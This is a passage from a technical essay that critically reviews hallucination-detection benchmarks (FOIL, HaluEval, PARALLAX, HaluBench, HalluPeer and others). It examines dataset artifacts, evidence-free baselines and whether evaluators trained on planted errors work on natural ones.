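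They don't trace the exact cause, but the split between training and test data suggests one. Shekhar and colleagues put different noun pairs in the two sets, but the sets shared nearly all their replacement nouns. The training set used 70 and the test set 71, all from the same list of 73. Suppose, as an invented example, that "kite" appears in 300 false training captions and 100 correct ones. A classifier can learn that a caption with "kite" is false three times in four, whichever noun it replaced, and that tendency may well continue in the test set. Choosing the most probable false caption could have made this worse by repeatedly favouring the same few common nouns. Odd combinations, such as a ball and a sidewalk with newspaper boxes, would also have helped a classifier spot false captions.

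It is less clear why the original blind model scored so low. Madhyastha and colleagues also trained a text-only network of the same general type, and it scored 85.1%. Their version of the data was about a quarter smaller than the one Shekhar and colleagues describe, so the two groups may not have used identical captions. Differences in training could also explain the gap. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias in private correspondence and said they were working on a fix. The problem seems limited to nouns, since Madhyastha and colleagues found no such bias in companion datasets with swapped verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions.

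The short list of nouns also favoured CHAIR, an older tool for finding hallucinated objects. CHAIR searches a caption for words from the MS-COCO list and flags any object that appears in neither the photograph's labels nor its other captions. Unlike a blind evaluator, it uses evidence about the photograph, but it recognises only the objects on its list. Every planted error in FOIL is on that list. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) found that CHAIR scored 92.5 on FOIL, on a measure where the baseline is 50. They then built a similar dataset, nocaps-FOIL, from photographs with a wider range of objects, and CHAIR's score dropped to 58.3.

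Petryk and colleagues attribute the drop to objects outside CHAIR's list. That can't be the whole explanation, because CHAIR scored only 57.8 on the part of nocaps-FOIL closest to MS-COCO. The choice of replacement words may also have mattered. CHAIR's score above 90 on FOIL gave little indication of how well it would detect the same kind of error made with different words.

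## Finding patterns by withholding the evidence

The text-only networks that exposed the bias in FOIL are evidence-free baselines, meaning simple predictors that don't see the information the task should require. To build one for a benchmark of summaries, a researcher trains a small classifier on only the summaries and their labels, then tests it on new summaries, again without the articles. Judging whether a summary is faithful requires its article, so if the classifier beats chance (the score from always giving the most common label), the summaries must contain patterns that reveal some of the labels.

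The classifier should be small because a large language model could reject "Belfast, a city in America" from memory, without the article. Its score would reflect both construction patterns and knowledge of the world. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They think using knowledge of the world may be justifiable, but are more doubtful about using statistical irregularities learned from the dataset.

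### Guessing from half of the input

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studied a large collection called SNLI. Its builders had shown crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A simple classifier that received only the workers' sentences labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35%.

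The workers' shortcuts left patterns in the sentences they wrote. They often made a false sentence by adding a negative word such as "nobody", and a possibly true one by adding a purpose. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". "Cat" became a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Some patterns may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors." as an example of a true sentence. Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of true sentences.

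Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the blind classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Their conclusion that such models rely heavily on the patterns seems too strong. A model that merely copied the blind classifier would score 0% on the hard examples, so a score of 72.7% means that the best model also relied heavily on the premise.

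Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their blind classifier did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. On one of the ten, which a program had generated from an older resource, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that read both sentences was 80.6%.

One dataset where the blind classifier failed, DPR, is close to an entity-swap benchmark. DPR takes a sentence like "People raise dogs because they are obedient" and replaces the pronoun with the right noun for one class and the wrong noun for the other. The blind classifier scored 50%, the same as guessing. Since both classes contain a replacement, the replacement itself doesn't reveal the class. But the best published model scored no better when given both sentences, so the models of the time may have been too weak to find a pattern in such a small dataset.

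### Metrics that follow copied wording

An evidence-free baseline can't find shortcuts that use the article. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) looked for one such shortcut in two evaluators, FactCC and DAE, a later classifier by Goyal and Durrett. It compared the evaluators' scores for summaries by 16 models with human ratings of faithfulness. It also compared the scores with density, a measure that ignores a summary's meaning and gives only the average length of the passages copied from the article.

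FactCC's scores correlated more strongly with density (0.59) than with the human ratings (0.36), as did DAE's (0.76 and 0.38). Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC did.

Copied text tends to be faithful, so any good evaluator will correlate somewhat with density. But if FactCC and density were related only because both track faithfulness, their correlation would be only about 0.36 × 0.38, or 0.14. Correcting for noise in the human ratings would raise that estimate, but the ratings would have to be very poor for it to reach 0.59. A likelier explanation is FactCC's training data, in which many of the consistent claims were sentences copied from articles.

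This matters when someone uses an evaluator to choose between summarisation models. Across all pairs of the 16 models, DAE picked the more faithful one 80% of the time, FactCC 79% and density 81%. When Durmus and colleagues considered only models that were faithful without copying much, DAE and FactCC were each right 38% of the time and density 40%, all worse than chance.

The best evidence that copying caused these mistakes is an experiment in which an evaluator was retrained on FactCC's data while being penalised for encoding density. Its correlation with density was 0.28, and it ranked 59% of the difficult pairs correctly, compared with 28% for a nearly identical evaluator without the penalty.

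Durmus and colleagues also tested length and perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text), but only on evaluators of chatbot replies, most of which judge general quality, not faithfulness. On one set of conversations, an evaluator called USL-H had a correlation of 0.51 with reply length and 0.50 with human ratings. On another, MAUDE had a correlation of 0.24 with perplexity and 0.14 with human ratings. On a third set, though, USL-H was only weakly related to any of these. One evaluator that does judge faithfulness was trained on altered evidence to assess whether a reply agrees with a Wikipedia passage. It had a correlation of 0.51 with density and 0.37 with human judgements.

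### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most heavily used sets of planted errors. It contains 10,000 false examples each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation, as well as 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses labelled by people.

For question answering, ChatGPT received a question, the right answer and a passage with the relevant facts, and was told to write a plausible but wrong answer. It could contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, each in a different way, then picked the more plausible one. In one example the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

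The instructions allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, presumably to keep the lengths similar. But many right answers are only a word or two long, so five extra words can make the false answer several times longer. ChatGPT also didn't always keep to the limit. For a question about which city two skyscrapers are in, the false answer is a 13-word sentence that places them in Albany, when "New York City" would have been a complete right answer.

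High overlap with the source passage is also a sign of hallucination in HaluEval, the reverse of what Durmus and colleagues found in real summaries. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that the false answers and dialogue replies share more wording with their sources than the faithful ones do, and attributes this to ChatGPT being instructed to make them plausible. Length may contribute, because a one-word answer can't match much of a long passage. An evaluator that learned to flag high overlap would do well on this part of HaluEval but would flag the most faithful summaries elsewhere.

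In the standard test, an evaluator sees one answer to each question, either the right one or the false one. ChatGPT classified 62.6% correctly, or 76.8% when it also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia. When Li and colleagues showed it the right answer for comparison, its accuracy fell to 49.2%.

### The PARALLAX study

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used HaluEval differently in *PARALLAX*, putting both answers in the language model's prompt. They treat this as a feature of the benchmark, but whoever runs the test chooses whether to do it. *CHORD* (2026), for example, has the model answer HaluEval's questions itself and never shows it the false answer.

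*PARALLAX* covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models and 6 collections. Most of the methods use a model's activations, while others use its word probabilities or compare several of its answers. The study applies all 22 methods to only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. It applies only a few methods to the other 11 models, and only on two of the collections.

Four of the collections have prompts that contain both answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as "live", meaning that a model answered freely and someone labelled the answers afterwards.

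Their control for patterns in the wording, the similarity score already mentioned, is

s(r) = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of numbers, one per word, which are larger for words that are frequent in that text and rare in others. The cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" would score somewhere in between, and "Conservative" and "Labour Party" would score 0.

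The table compares the control's AUROC with those of five of the methods, all using Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT is a probe trained on how activations change between four upper layers. SAPLMA is an older probe that uses a single layer. Activation variance measures how much activations differ across ten sampled answers, and SelfCheckGPT checks ten answers for contradictions. PRISM is a probe that first prompts the model to consider whether the text is true.

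| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the HaluEval test on answers the model generated live, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They conclude that most of the original score came from how the test was constructed, and that much of the field's reported progress has the same cause.

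### Problems with the PARALLAX figures

**The control's formula can't produce its AUROC score.** AUROC measures how well a detector ranks hallucinated answers above correct ones, so every answer needs its own score, but the formula gives only one number for each pair of answers. If both answers in a pair receive that number, the hallucinated and correct answers have identical sets of scores and AUROC is exactly 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how they ranked single answers.

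The control may have scored each answer by its similarity to the reference. A correct answer identical to the reference would then score 1 and nearly every false answer would score less, which fits the 0.98 on HaluEval. But this method should come close to 1 on any collection of such pairs, and the control reached only 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The method would also separate right answers from wrong ones even if the construction left no pattern, because it compares them with the answer key.

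They may instead have trained a classifier on the words of single answers. That would be a true evidence-free baseline and could plausibly give all the published figures, but it doesn't match the formula. Until someone settles this, the 0.98 is poor evidence of how much a single HaluEval answer reveals about its label, and the differences in length and overlap are better evidence.

**The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 has several possible causes.** The live test took the two answers out of the prompt, but it also replaced ChatGPT's planted errors with Llama's own and required new labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't describe how they made those labels. Mistakes in them would lower the score, but probably not by this much. With equal classes and a share e of labels wrong at random,

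observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Wrong labels alone would lower the score from 0.96 to 0.62 only if 37% of the labels were wrong. A cleaner experiment would keep HaluEval's answers and labels and remove only the competing answer from the prompt.

The starting score is also uncertain. Besides the 0.96, *PARALLAX* gives DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval as 0.91 in a table of statistical checks and as 0.64 in a table on how well probes transfer between collections. If 0.64 is the right figure for the ordinary test, generating the answers live made almost no difference to the score.

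**The main table doesn't show the claimed link between the control and the detectors.** When recalculated from all 22 methods in the table, the share of variation that the control explains is less than 1%, not 81%, because most methods scored close to 0.5 whatever the control scored. Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have used only some of the methods, but they don't say so.

According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in the table PRISM scores 0.39 and activation variance scores 0.78. The other 19 methods with a score fall between 0.46 and 0.57. If the scores come from the fifth of the data that was held back for testing, they are based on about 100 answers, 31 of them hallucinated. Random guessing on a test that small would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so chance could explain the 0.39 but not the 0.78. Either the 0.78 is a mistake or activation variance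 does detect many of RAGTruth's errors, which would contradict the claim that the benchmark is unsolved.

The table in *PARALLAX* gives the control a value of 0.77 on HaluBench, which is above chance, and no value on RAGTruth, where there is no second answer to compare. A diagram in the same paper puts the control at about 0.50, or chance, on both of these live collections. The diagram also reports that the control explains only 8% of the variation in the detectors' scores on live collections, but that percentage can't be calculated with a value for just one collection.

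### Most of HaluBench is planted

HaluBench's origins explain why the control might do well on it. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled about 15,000 examples from six sources:

- 10,000 come from HaluEval's question-answering data.
- 4,000 come from four sets of questions about finance, medicine and other subjects. Half of these have wrong answers, which GPT-4o made by changing the correct answer "subtly".
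- 900 come from RAGTruth, whose errors are natural. Of these, 160 contain hallucinations.

About 94% of HaluBench comes from collections with planted errors, and two thirds of it comes from HaluEval, the collection that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider most contaminated. Most of HaluBench's labels follow from how the answers were made, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as freely generated answers that an automated judge labelled. People checked 200 examples from the four altered sets and agreed with 94% of the labels.

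Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 HaluBench examples, half of them hallucinated. If they sampled at random within each class, only five or six of the 250 hallucinations would be natural errors. That would undermine their main positive finding, that DRIFT and SAPLMA reach 0.91 on live answers. Two of their other results are also consistent with a simple pattern in the data. Their best method needed only twenty training examples to reach its full performance on HaluBench, and a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored higher on HaluBench (0.725) than on HaluEval (0.640).

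RAGTruth is therefore the only live collection in the study, and nearly all the methods failed on it. *PARALLAX* may well be right that detectors do much worse without planted answers, but its evidence comes from one collection and one model.

The simplest baseline that ignores the evidence is to give the same answer every time, and it is useful for natural errors too. Ravi and colleagues trained an evaluator, also called Lynx, mostly on planted errors. Its larger version was right on 80.2% of the RAGTruth examples, while calling every answer faithful would have been right on 82.2%.

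### A low score doesn't mean a clean benchmark

A baseline may miss a pattern because it is too weak or badly trained, as probably happened with the original blind model for FOIL. It will also miss any pattern that appears only when the two parts of the input are combined.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a deliberately spoiled dataset. Each label is encoded by a pair of code words, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. Either word alone is compatible with every label, so a classifier that sees only one of the sentences can do no better than chance. A model that sees both can look up the combination and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

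FactCC's training data contains a natural version of this. A classifier that compares each claim with the article can learn to pass exact copies and flag near-copies. A classifier given only the claim can't learn this shortcut, so relying on it alone might make the data look cleaner than it is. Shallow measures that use the article, such as density, are therefore a useful addition to evidence-free baselines.

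A baseline for an agent benchmark can even ignore the text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested baselines that use only the position of each step on benchmarks in which an evaluator must find the step where an agent's attempt at a task went wrong. In one benchmark, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive mistake in only 11.1% of the failures. In the rest, the choice of labelled step is a matter of convention. Where such cases dominate, the labelled step is nearly always the last one, so a rule that always chooses the last step is almost always right. Position was nearly useless on the failures with a confirmed mistake.

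### A high score doesn't mean that evaluators cheat

A successful baseline proves that a pattern exists, but a given evaluator may not use it. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval in a test where DRIFT scored 0.96. ChatGPT did no better than guessing when it saw the right answer beside HaluEval's false one, even though the two often differ in obvious ways. It had not been trained on those examples, so it had little chance to learn what the differences meant.

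Subtracting the baseline's score from the evaluator's doesn't show whether the two follow the same pattern. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that this difference combines gains and losses. Suppose a baseline is right on 70 of 100 summaries and an evaluator on 75. The evaluator might be right on the same 70 and 5 more, or it might be right on 25 of the 30 that the baseline missed and wrong on 20 that the baseline got right. In the second case, it can hardly be following the same pattern as the baseline.

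A more direct test is to change the evidence but keep the pattern. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) started with examples that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis had labelled correctly. It then edited the premise so that a different label became right, leaving the hypothesis and any pattern in it unchanged. Models trained on both sentences still used the premise, even when the hypothesis strongly suggested the old label. These were natural language inference models, so hallucination evaluators could behave differently.

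*Auditing Failure Attribution* does the reverse to test evaluators of agents. It moves one cue within the record of an agent's attempt and leaves the mistake in place, so any change in the evaluator's answer must come from moving the cue.

A researcher could also change the evidence for the summary that calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom". If the researcher adds that description to the article, it is no longer a hallucination in the summary. An evaluator that checks the summary against the article should stop flagging it, while one that has learned to flag descriptions after names will still flag it.

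## Trained on planted errors, tested on real ones

The third premise is that planted errors resemble natural ones closely enough for an evaluator's skill to carry over. The direct test is to train an evaluator on planted errors and then run it on text in which people have labelled models' real mistakes. Researchers have done this since 2019, and the evaluators' performance has ranged from encouraging to no better than guessing.

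### FactCC on model-written summaries

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences written by summarisation models and compared it with two classifiers of the same design trained on human-written examples instead of planted errors. One was trained on MultiNLI, the general inference collection, and the other on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.15%, while the other two scored 51.51% and 52.07%, close to guessing. Kryściński and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI and FEVER differ too much from news, and that summarisation models make errors that neither collection contains.

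These figures probably overstate FactCC's lead. Its F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.09 for the other two. In the validation set that Kryściński and colleagues labelled alongside the test set, 14% of the examples contain an error. If the test set has about the same share, balanced accuracy and F1 together imply that FactCC caught about 61% of the errors and flagged 13% of the correct sentences. The MultiNLI classifier caught about 5% of the errors and flagged 2% of the correct sentences. It labelled nearly everything consistent, perhaps only because its threshold was badly set for this task.

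A second test in the same paper needs no threshold. The evaluator scores two claims about a sentence from an article, one correct and one incorrect, and has to score the correct one higher. FactCC ranked 30.0% of the pairs incorrectly, compared with 35.9% for a BERT classifier trained on general inference data and 32.4% for the best of the older inference models. On this test, FactCC's lead shrinks from more than 20 points to between 2 and 6.

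Kryściński and colleagues also used natural errors in developing FactCC. They saved several versions of the classifier during training and kept the one that did best on a labelled validation set containing such errors. Most of the mistakes it still made involved summaries that defied common sense. People spot these errors easily, but rules that plant them are hard to write.

### The errors that summarisation models make

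Two years later, Goyal and Durrett asked whether planted errors look like natural ones at all. They sorted errors into four groups:

- **Entity errors** get a name, date or quantity wrong.
- **Event errors** get wrong what happened, or who did it to whom.
- **Noun-phrase errors** attach a wrong or invented description to something.
- **Other errors** include bad grammar and repeated words.

They divided the first three groups into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the article, and extrinsic ones, which add to it. Then they labelled summaries from two collections by hand. On 50 summaries that both labelled, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on the category 84% of the time.

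On XSum, where a summary is one highly condensed sentence, 75% of the model-written summaries contained an error, and 60% of the errors were extrinsic. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic event errors. A typical one came from combining two facts. The summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

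Swap-based data matched neither collection. It consists mostly of entity errors, and its few event errors come almost entirely from swapped pronouns. A swap would not produce the sentence about the boys, because every name in it is correct.

Goyal and Durrett then trained classifiers on two kinds of planted error. The first kind followed FactCC's rules. For the second, they had a paraphrasing model write ten ranked versions of each reference summary and treated new information in the lowest-ranked one as an error. They hoped a model's own mistakes would be more realistic.

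They tried three types of classifier on each kind of data. The first judges the whole summary at once. The second, DAE, breaks the summary into grammatical links between pairs of words, checks each link against the article, and rejects the summary if any link fails. In the faulty summary "Seven games involving Nimes were arrested", the article supports the link between "seven" and "games" but not the link between "games" and "arrested". The third is a version of DAE that learns only from labels for whole summaries.

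The table gives the range of balanced accuracy, in percent, across the three types. The planted errors for each collection came from that collection.

| Training data | New planted errors | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and other rule-based edits | 94–96 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98 | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | not applicable | 56 (best model) | 66–79 |

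Every classifier did very well on new errors made by the same procedure as its training data. On natural errors, scores fell by about 20 points for CNN and Daily Mail and almost to chance for XSum. Paraphrases, which were supposed to be more realistic, were no better than swaps on XSum and worse on CNN and Daily Mail.

Goyal and Durrett also tracked accuracy during training. It rose steadily on planted errors but fluctuated on natural ones, especially for the swap-trained classifiers. Someone testing only on planted errors could not have told a good version of the classifier from a bad one.

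The last row of the table shows that training on human-labelled errors can help a great deal on one dataset but fail to carry over to natural errors in another. With 2,000 labelled summaries, DAE reached 78.7% on XSum, far above any result there from training on 40,000 or 50,000 planted examples. But on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best classifier trained on these labels reached only 55.9%, about 21 points below the best swap-trained one.

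These results are from 2021. The classifiers had about 110 million parameters, and the summaries came from models that predate today's language models. The percentages are weak evidence of how current evaluators perform, but the experiment is still a good template for testing them.

### Why a score falls

There are at least three reasons why an evaluator might do worse on natural errors than on planted ones:

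- It learned a pattern left by the edits, and natural text doesn't contain the pattern.
- It does check the text, but natural errors are more often of kinds that it is bad at catching.
- The subject matter or style of writing has changed, so that even familiar errors are harder to find.

In *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination detection, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Benchmarks differ in how their errors arose, what their labels mark and how predictions are scored. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or whole sentences. A comparison between planted and natural errors should therefore at least use the same measure for both.

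To tell the three causes apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time.

**A learned pattern.** The test here is to keep the kind of error and the subject matter, but plant the errors differently or in differently worded text. Zhang's tests of FactCCX did this. Put next to the result that Kryściński and colleagues report for FactCCX on natural errors, the scores are revealing:

| Test for FactCCX | Balanced accuracy |
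|---|---|
| Planted errors in sentences copied from articles | 97.4% |
| The same kinds of planted error in human-written summaries | 73.2% |
| Natural errors in model-written summaries | 72.9% |

Almost all of the drop comes between the first and second rows, neither of which contains natural errors. The most likely explanation is therefore that FactCCX had learned to rely on copied wording, rather than that models make different mistakes. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model-written summaries copied a good deal from their articles. That should have made them easier for FactCCX, though harder errors may have offset the advantage.

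On XSum there is a different sign of a learned pattern. The paraphrase-based data, and apparently the swap-based data too, used XSum's reference summaries as its clean examples. As Maynez and colleagues found, about 75% of those references are noisy or non-factual. An evaluator that really checked them against the articles would flag most of them, and the dataset would count each flag as a mistake. Even if it caught every planted error, its balanced accuracy could hardly exceed

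(100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5%

The classifiers scored 94% to 98%. They can't have done that by checking whether the article supported the summary, so they must have learned to recognise the edits, which would explain their near-chance accuracy on natural errors. The wrong labels violate the first premise, and they may have done as much damage here as any mismatch between planted and natural errors.

**A different mix of errors.** For this, a researcher needs natural errors sorted by type. Suppose that an evaluator catches a share r_k of the errors of type k, and that type k makes up a share w_k of all errors. The share it catches overall is

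R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator catches 95% of entity errors and 40% of event errors. If 90% of the planted errors concern entities and the rest concern events, it catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. If only 30% of the natural errors concern entities, the same evaluator should catch 56.5%. A measured result near 56% would mean that the different mix of error types explains the drop. A result of 35% would mean that the evaluator is worse at catching natural errors of one or both types than planted ones, and the researcher should check whether it relied on a pattern in the planted errors or whether the domain changed.

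*HalluGen* (2025) provides a parallel from image restoration, where a model sharpens a noisy image and may invent details. A detector trained only on planted errors had an AUROC of 0.91 on intrinsic ones, which contradict the original measurement, and 0.77 on extrinsic ones, which are compatible with it. On real restored images it scored 0.73, far below 0.91 but close to 0.77. If most real errors are extrinsic, the mix of error types could account for nearly all of the drop.

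The ideal test of whether a detector transfers to a new domain plants the same errors by the same method in a new kind of text. Goyal and Durrett did nearly the reverse with natural errors, keeping to XSum but changing the model that wrote the summaries. DAE classifiers trained on labelled summaries from the model under test averaged 79.2% across four models, while those trained only on other models' summaries averaged 79.7%. Switching to a new summarisation model therefore did not lower the average score, although all four models had learned from the same collection and probably made similar mistakes.

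So the fall from 78.7% to 55.9% between XSum and CNN/Daily Mail must come from something that changed with the collection. Goyal and Durrett attribute it to the different errors, but their experiment doesn't separate that cause from the other changes. The articles, the length of the summaries, the people who labelled them and the share that contained an error also differed. A classifier that has learned to flag most summaries may flag too many when only 14% contain an error.

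### Newer evaluators that carry over

One clear success in more recent work is *MiniCheck* (2024), which trained small evaluators on 14,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4 wrote or summarised documents for these examples so that one text supported a claim and another did not. The best evaluator, with 770 million parameters, also learned from 21,000 human-written inference examples. The test set combined ten collections with human-labelled errors, none of them planted. On this set, the evaluator matched GPT-4, then a leading model, at about 1/400 of the cost, and beat earlier specialised evaluators by 4 to 10 points.

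This is strong evidence that an evaluator can learn from synthetic data and still work on natural errors, across news, dialogue, science and health. The synthetic examples made up only two fifths of the training data, so how much they contributed to this success is less clear.

*HAD* (2025) also reports that detectors trained mostly on planted errors did well on benchmarks outside their training data. But it concludes that synthetic data can't fully capture how varied and complex natural hallucinations are. Each of its training texts contains a single faulty passage, whereas real output often contains several, which sometimes overlap.

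### Mistakes in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the newest tests on mistakes that people made. It counts a review of a scientific paper as hallucinated if the review makes a claim about the paper that the paper doesn't support. Lin and colleagues started with scientists' reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They used the language model Qwen3-32B to plant errors by rewriting single sentences, each with one of 205 narrowly defined errors, such as a wrong citation year. They then trained detectors on the altered reviews.

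To test whether the detectors had merely learned Qwen's style, the researchers made new test sets in which two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, planted the errors following the same instructions. F1 fell by at most 2 points with Mistral and rose slightly with Llama. Moving from one conference to the other also made little difference.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their detector doesn't just exploit superficial traces of the editing. The experiment rules out patterns specific to Qwen as the explanation, but not patterns that language models share. In all these test sets, a language model wrote the faulty sentences, while the clean ones came from the original reviews. The models also received the same instructions, so any pattern caused by those instructions would appear whichever model did the editing. Training a detector on the reviews without the papers would show how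 well such patterns alone reveal the errors, but Lin and colleagues don't report that baseline.

Their test on authentic reviews avoids the problem because nobody had edited those reviews. Two experts checked 1,161 NeurIPS reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations. The table compares the detectors, which were trained only on planted errors in ICLR reviews, with models that had no such training. The balanced accuracies were calculated from the published counts.

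| Evaluator | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 92% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors, but its long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 100%, since a detector with a rate of 83% would still find all 20 about once in forty attempts. For Claude Opus 4.7, which missed three, the plausible range is 62% to 97%. The difference between them could easily be luck, and the single error separating the trained Qwen3-32B from the untrained one is no evidence that training helped.

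The false alarm rates are more informative because they are measured on over a thousand clean reviews. Training cut the rate from 29.5% to 22.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 34.0% to 23.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Reductions of that size are very unlikely to be chance, so training on planted errors did teach these models something useful for real reviews, mainly not to flag correct ones.

Training on planted errors improved detection of real ones less than the planted test suggested. On planted errors in NeurIPS reviews, training on ICLR data raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23 points, from 63% to 86%. On authentic reviews, balanced accuracy rose by only 6 points. The trained detector did about equally well in both settings, but the untrained one did much better on the authentic reviews than on the planted errors. Perhaps the errors that experts notice when reading a whole review are blatant ones that any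 capable model can find, but 20 errors are too few to be sure.

Lin and colleagues also ran a trained detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and checked 200 of the passages it flagged. Only 11 were real hallucinations. Some of the false alarms were exaggerated claims that reviewers had quoted from the papers they were reviewing.

The 11 real cases look like planted errors. One reviewer wrote that a system used the language model phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Another described a method as minimising a quantity that it maximises. But a detector trained on planted errors selected these cases, and it would tend to pick out errors that resemble its training data. The cases show that such mistakes occur, but not what share of reviewers' mistakes they represent.

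### Detectors that fail without any planting

Evaluators trained on natural errors can fail just as badly on data that differs from their training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied detectors that use a language model's internal activations. The training data came from RAGTruth, in which people labelled errors that models made in three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data.

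The best published detector, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 on answers by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. When Dubanowska and colleagues scored the three tasks separately, its AUROC was only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The combined score was higher than all three because the model hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions but in only about half of the other answers. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71.

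A detector could easily learn this rule, since the structured data gives that task's prompts a distinctive format. A simple probe identified the task from the model's activations without error. RAGTruth's errors were not planted, but combining three tasks in one dataset created a pattern much like those created by editing.

The detectors then judged answers to questions from SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia. AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51 for a simple probe, from 0.75 to 0.55 for SAPLMA and from 0.73 to 0.52 for ReDeEP. The task rule can't be the whole explanation, because RAGTruth's questions and SQuAD's both ask for an answer based on a short passage, and the AUROC of a probe trained only on RAGTruth's questions still fell from 0.69 to 0.51.

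The SQuAD labels are less reliable than RAGTruth's because a language model made them by comparing each answer with a reference. But random labeling mistakes would lower the simple probe's score from 0.80 to 0.51 only if nearly half the labels were wrong, which isn't believable for such an easy comparison.

Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a detector that transfers, or a pair of datasets between which existing detectors transfer. Their results concern probes and similar methods on small models, so they don't contradict the success of *MiniCheck*, which reads the text itself. But they mean that a detector's failure to transfer doesn't prove that planted data was at fault. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison in *PARALLAX* doesn't prove it either, because it changed both the collection and the way the errors arose.

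### A translation detector with no natural labels

Some detectors have never been tested on labelled natural errors. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, who planted errors in English translations of Sinhala sentences, state that transfer to natural errors "remains unverified". Instead, they carefully check for learned patterns.

Their detector had an AUROC of 0.970 on new planted errors. When they replaced each Sinhala sentence with an unrelated one of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.54. The detector also flagged 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their true Sinhala sources and 100% when they were paired with the wrong ones, so it does use the source. But a second detector, trained without any Sinhala, still reached 0.850 on the planted errors. The edits leave plenty of traces in the English, and the first detector may use those as well as the source.

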